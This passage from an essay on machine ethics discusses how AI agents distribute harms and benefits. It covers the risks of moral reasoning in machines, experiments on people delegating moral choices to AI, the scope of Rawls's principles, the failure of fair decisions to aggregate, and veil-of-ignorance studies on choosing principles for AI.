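They end by proposing a moratorium on selling robots marketed as having ethical reasoning skills, and would prefer to call such machines "safe robots". A manufacturer could comply by changing the label. If a carmaker advertised a car with the Munich planner only as safe, the car would still weigh a cyclist's risk against an oncoming driver's, and buyers would know less about how it did so.

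### Failure, manipulation and lost responsibility

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, offer a better test of when safe design stops being enough. They call a setting *morally complex* if nobody can write a complete rule for it and the possible situations are too varied to list. A factory that must stop its machines whenever a person walks in is not morally complex, because the rule is simple even though detecting the person may be difficult. A hospital is morally complex if one system manages all its treatment decisions, because the system has to decide which groups of patients come first. People can judge a system that recommends a single cancer treatment by whether fewer patients fall ill or die. Such figures can't settle whether the hospital's system chose the right priorities, so people also need to know its reasons.

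Moral reasoning creates risks of its own. A machine that reasons well from false information or bad examples will still reach bad conclusions, and even a slight bias matters when thousands of hospitals use the same program. Hackers or dishonest designers could corrupt the machine, and if it is good at giving moral explanations, they could use those explanations to persuade people to accept what it does. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that machines without moral reasoning are also open to error and corruption, but they worry that moral reasoning may be especially vulnerable.

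They also warn that a sufficiently sophisticated machine might become a *moral patient*, something whose own interests count, though they thought this unlikely for the machines of 2018. If it happened, a machine that distributes harm would have to include itself among those who might be harmed, and its designers would have to specify how much its interests counted.

The risk to human responsibility is more immediate. Cave and colleagues apply the "automation paradox" to moral judgement. Automation hides people's incompetence by correcting their mistakes, erodes their skills through lack of practice, and tends to fail in the unusual cases where they need those skills most. Cave and colleagues cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall. Similarly, a nurse who hasn't had to decide which patient to see first for years may have to do so on an exceptionally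 bad night, when the system can't cope. Keeping humans in the loop is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, unless they regularly make some of the decisions themselves.

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested whether people use machines to avoid responsibility, in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Participants could either choose between giving $5 for a mosquito net for one child and giving $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or delegate the choice. Some could delegate only to another participant and others only to an AI.

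| Share who delegated | To a person | To an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First study, mostly students | 6.75% | 17% |
| Second study, Germany and the United States | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Second study, real donations only | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Second study, hypothetical donations only | 20.7% | 25.9% |

When the donations were real, people became more willing to delegate to an AI and less willing to delegate to a person. Those who delegated also felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to an AI. This fits the worry about responsibility, but the reasons people gave in the first study fit it less well. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech suspect that the belief in a better decision was partly an excuse, because participants rated AI's abilities higher when they could delegate a real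 decision to it. The difference was small (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). The AI had learned from participants who made the choice themselves, so it imitated other people's decisions. In every condition, most participants made the decision themselves.

An explicit principle of distribution may reduce this problem. If a hospital has to adopt and publish the rule its scheduling agent follows, somebody has visibly decided who waits, and patients know whom to complain to. If the hospital buys an agent and lets it work without such a rule, its managers can more easily tell themselves that the software decided.

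### Rawls and the basic structure

A different objection is that machines should not apply principles of distribution, even though distribution matters. Leben took maximin from Rawls for his collision algorithm, but Rawls meant his principles only for the basic structure of society, which includes the constitution, property law, the economy and the family. The Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, starts from this restriction in arguing that algorithms may never be entirely fair.

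*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) explains Rawls's two reasons for the restriction. First, if the rules for major institutions are fair, people can be relatively free to pursue their own goals elsewhere. A woman who gives her savings to her daughter, for example, doesn't have to check whether somebody else's daughter is poorer. Second, many individual choices can add up to great inequality even if none of them is wrong. Institutions such as taxation have to correct this to maintain what Rawls called *background justice*.

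Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replies that AI is becoming part of the basic structure of society. Courts use risk scores to help decide bail and parole, governments use algorithms to decide who is eligible for welfare, and banks use them to decide who gets a loan. These systems change the institutions that use them. A lender who labels a borrower a bad risk and charges her more makes her more likely to default.

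Gabriel argues that such systems meet both of Rawls's conditions for applying principles of justice. The systems help maintain or undermine background justice, because they turn people's past choices into future opportunities. They also have a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's prospects in life. If he is right, a national welfare system that uses AI has to satisfy the difference principle, along with equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

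This is convincing for welfare and bail, but it doesn't extend to every machine that affects people. An agent that fills one clinic's calendar is hardly a major social institution, though it might be if every clinic in the country used it. A single car crash is not part of the basic structure, but the rule that determines how much room millions of cars give to cyclists more plausibly is. The boundary is disputed even for human institutions. In a law-review essay, Freeman discusses the view of David Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kevin Kordana that Rawls's principles should also shape contract law and tort law, which covers compensation for accidents. On that view, the principles would apply to the rules about who pays after a crash, but they still wouldn't settle whom the car should hit.

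The argument from personal freedom is also weaker for machines. A person needs some room to favour her own projects and family, but a scheduling agent has neither. Its owner may have both, which is a reason to let a personal assistant favour the person it works for. Several principles of fairness also don't depend on Rawls. Broome's theory, that people should receive goods in proportion to their claims, applies to two patients and one bottle of medicine as readily as to a tax system. The objection therefore counts against citing Rawls to justify programming a car with maximin, but it doesn't show that the car should ignore who bears the risk.

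Some proposals go much further than Gabriel's. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* recommends that *all* inequalities affected by AI systems be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. If an engineer took this to mean that an agent should apply maximin to every decision, the least advantaged could end up worse off.

### When fair decisions add up badly

Suppose an agent makes two decisions about Ann and Ben. In the first, it can give them 3 units of well-being each, or 2 to Ann and 5 to Ben. In the second, it can give them 3 each, or 6 to Ann and 2 to Ben. Maximin selects the equal split both times, because the worse-off person then gets 3 units instead of 2.

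| First decision | Second decision | Ann's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 6 | 6 |
| Equal | Unequal | 9 | 5 |
| Unequal | Equal | 5 | 8 |
| Unequal | Unequal | 8 | 7 |

Both of them would be better off with the two unequal splits, so by protecting the worst-off person in each decision, the agent has harmed the worst-off person overall. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, calls this problem a missing *aggregation property*. If the difference principle had this property, the whole would satisfy the principle whenever every part did.

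Keeping a record of what each person has received, as some learning agents do, does not solve the problem by itself. At the first decision Ann and Ben both have nothing, so the record makes no difference and the agent splits equally. At the second they have 3 each, and the options would bring their totals to either 6 each or 9 for Ann and 5 for Ben, so the agent splits equally again. To reach 8 for Ann and 7 for Ben, the agent has to know at the first decision that a second one is coming, that it will involve the same two people, and that it will offer Ann a large gain. It also needs the record, because an agent that had no record of the first decision would choose the equal split in the second and leave Ann with 5.

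The agent must also assign a fairly high probability, *p*, to the second decision coming up. If the agent starts with the unequal split, the worst-off person ends up with 7 if there is a second decision and 2 if there isn't, for an average of 2 + 5*p*. If it starts with the equal split, she gets 6 or 3, for an average of 3 + 3*p*. The unequal start is better only if *p* is above one half. (An ex ante agent, which averages each person's prospects before comparing them, needs a probability above one third.) A clinic's agent may well be able to predict that both patients will be back next month, but a car that passes a cyclist will probably never meet her again, or at least won't recognise her.

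Finally, it has to make sense to add up the effects of the two decisions. For Ann, a high payment in April can make up for a low one in March. But a very pleasant week might not make up for an earlier decision that left her in agony for a week, and nothing could make up for a decision that killed her.

Adding up square roots can have the same problem as maximin. It gives the right answer for Ann and Ben, but it fails if the unequal splits are 1 and 6, then 6 and 1. Each unequal split scores 3.45 and an equal split scores 3.46, so the agent splits equally twice and they get 6 each instead of 7. The plain sum avoids this problem, which is an advantage of minimising total harm. Choosing the largest total in each decision also gives the largest total overall, as long as one decision doesn't affect the options in the next. But the overall result can still be unfair. If the unequal splits were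 2 and 5, then 1 and 7, an agent using the plain sum would choose both and leave Ann with 3 and Ben with 12.

Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, show that the difficulty is more general. Two unfair distributions can cancel out, and two that are fair in isolation can be unfair together. Suppose ten hospitals each have one place on a drug trial, and Carol's claim to a place is always slightly stronger than Dan's. Each hospital can defend giving its place to Carol, but if each place is worth having, Dan can reasonably complain that she got all ten.

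No single hospital's agent can prevent this without knowing what the others have done. The agents could in principle share their records, but one that tracked everything each person had ever gained or lost would hold a frightening amount of information about them. Gabriel suggests that Rawls's basic liberties may now have to include protection against invasive surveillance. A designer who cares about both fairness and privacy has to either leave some unfairness uncorrected or let an institution correct it using less information.

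*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, suggests that taxing billionaires or paying everyone a basic income may do more about inequality than putting the difference principle into individual algorithms. This is surely right for inequalities of money. If a bank's model minimises total losses and leaves some people poorer, the government can compensate them through the tax system without knowing how the model works.

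Taxes are much less useful for harms caused on the road or in a clinic. A government can pay an injured cyclist for her lost earnings but can't give her back her leg, and money is poor compensation for a diagnosis that came six months late. The case for building fairness into a machine is therefore strongest where nobody can repair the harm afterwards. In those situations, the agent often also has the least information about what else will happen to the people involved.

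### Who chooses the principle

People disagree about fairness, and a company that puts its own view into a widely used machine imposes that view on everyone else. Cave and colleagues call this "value imperialism" and say programmers may do it without realizing. They add that some dilemmas may have no correct answer. The machine still has to act, so the rule of thumb its designers choose will decide these cases for a great many people.

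Google DeepMind (2020) described two ways to find principles that people with different values could accept. One is to look for values that most people already share. Human rights are the most promising candidate because they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. This approach may work well for setting limits on what a machine can do to people, but it is less helpful for deciding which of two patients to see first, since neither has a right to be first.

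The other way is to use the veil of ignorance as an actual procedure. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies that tried this with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group with three computer programs posing as people. Everyone harvested trees in their own field, and some fields had far more trees than others. Participants expected a bonus that rose with their harvest. Each participant had to choose the principle an AI assistant would follow, which was either to help those with the poorest fields or to collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest.

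Participants behind the veil chose before learning which field was theirs, while the control group already knew. The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst off. An odds ratio of 2.6, for example, would turn a 50–50 split into about 72 to 28.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
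| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The effect appeared again when the team repeated the experiment, but it was much smaller in the two large studies than in the first. Oddly, it also appeared in the fourth study, where there was nobody else to be fair to.

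Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again, focusing mainly on people who would now lose by it. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst off behind the veil chose that principle again, compared with 30% in the control group. The veil made little difference among people who had chosen the largest harvest, with 29% of those behind it and 33% of the control group repeating their choice. The result for helping the worst off is encouraging for anyone who wants a principle that people will still accept when they lose by it, although the second round was hypothetical and nobody lost any money.

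Harsanyi predicted that people behind a veil would maximise the average, but most of these participants didn't. Fear of getting a poor field doesn't seem to fully explain their choices. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, political views at most 2.5%, and mentions of fairness in participants' stated reasons 51%. But participants gave those reasons after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst off will naturally mention fairness.

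The fifth study raises a more serious doubt, because with the neutral labels the veil no longer had a significant effect on participants' choice, even though they still saw charts of what each principle would do. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need a description in words to reason about principles. Another possibility is that the phrase "most disadvantaged" helped persuade participants. Anyone who used the procedure to choose a real principle would have to write the descriptions, and their wording could influence the result.

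The experiments also offered only two principles. In the earlier example of home-care visits, someone who prefers roster Y (70, 60 and 40) to both X (90, 90 and 10) and Z (50 each) can't express this if only X and Z are available. So the results support some priority for the worse off, but they can't show how much. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people favoured a guaranteed minimum combined with a high total. They recommend testing such mixtures, and running experiments in other countries and with more realistic uses of AI.

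Asking language models what people would choose behind the veil would be cheaper than asking people, but the answer would depend on the model. In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues put such questions to four open-source models. Phi4 tended towards equality, while Gemma3 favoured utilitarian or riskier outcomes.

Voting is a more familiar procedure, and Cave and colleagues list it with courts, mediation and public consultation as ways societies settle disagreements. Its weakness is that voters usually know roughly how each option would affect them. If the three people in the home-care example voted between X and Z, the first two would choose X and leave the third with 10. The same two would also choose a distribution of 51, 51 and 0 over Z, although it leaves the third person with nothing and lowers the total from 150 to 102. Minorities such as cyclists and patients with rare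 diseases therefore have good reason to worry about a vote on how machines should treat them.

In public deliberation, people are asked to give reasons that others could accept, which makes a split of 51, 51 and 0 harder to defend. Gabriel draws a similar requirement from Rawls's *publicity condition*, which holds that citizens must be able to know and accept the grounds of their institutions. Under this requirement, a company that deploys AI in a public service could not justify the system by the company's own goals alone. It would have to test the system beforehand and explain its performance in non-technical language. Members of a citizens' panel can't be expected to have a view about γ, the strength of priority for the worse off, but they can compare rosters, and engineers can work out which values of γ fit their answers. Deliberation doesn't guarantee agreement, though. Germany's ethics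 commission could not agree on whom a car should save when it can't save everyone.

Letting users choose a machine's settings avoids the need for agreement, and it works well when the user bears most of the consequences. A patient can decide how often a care robot should remind him to take his pills. But if patients could decide how much their own claims count in the queue for a scanner, they would all choose the highest setting and the order of the queue would not change.
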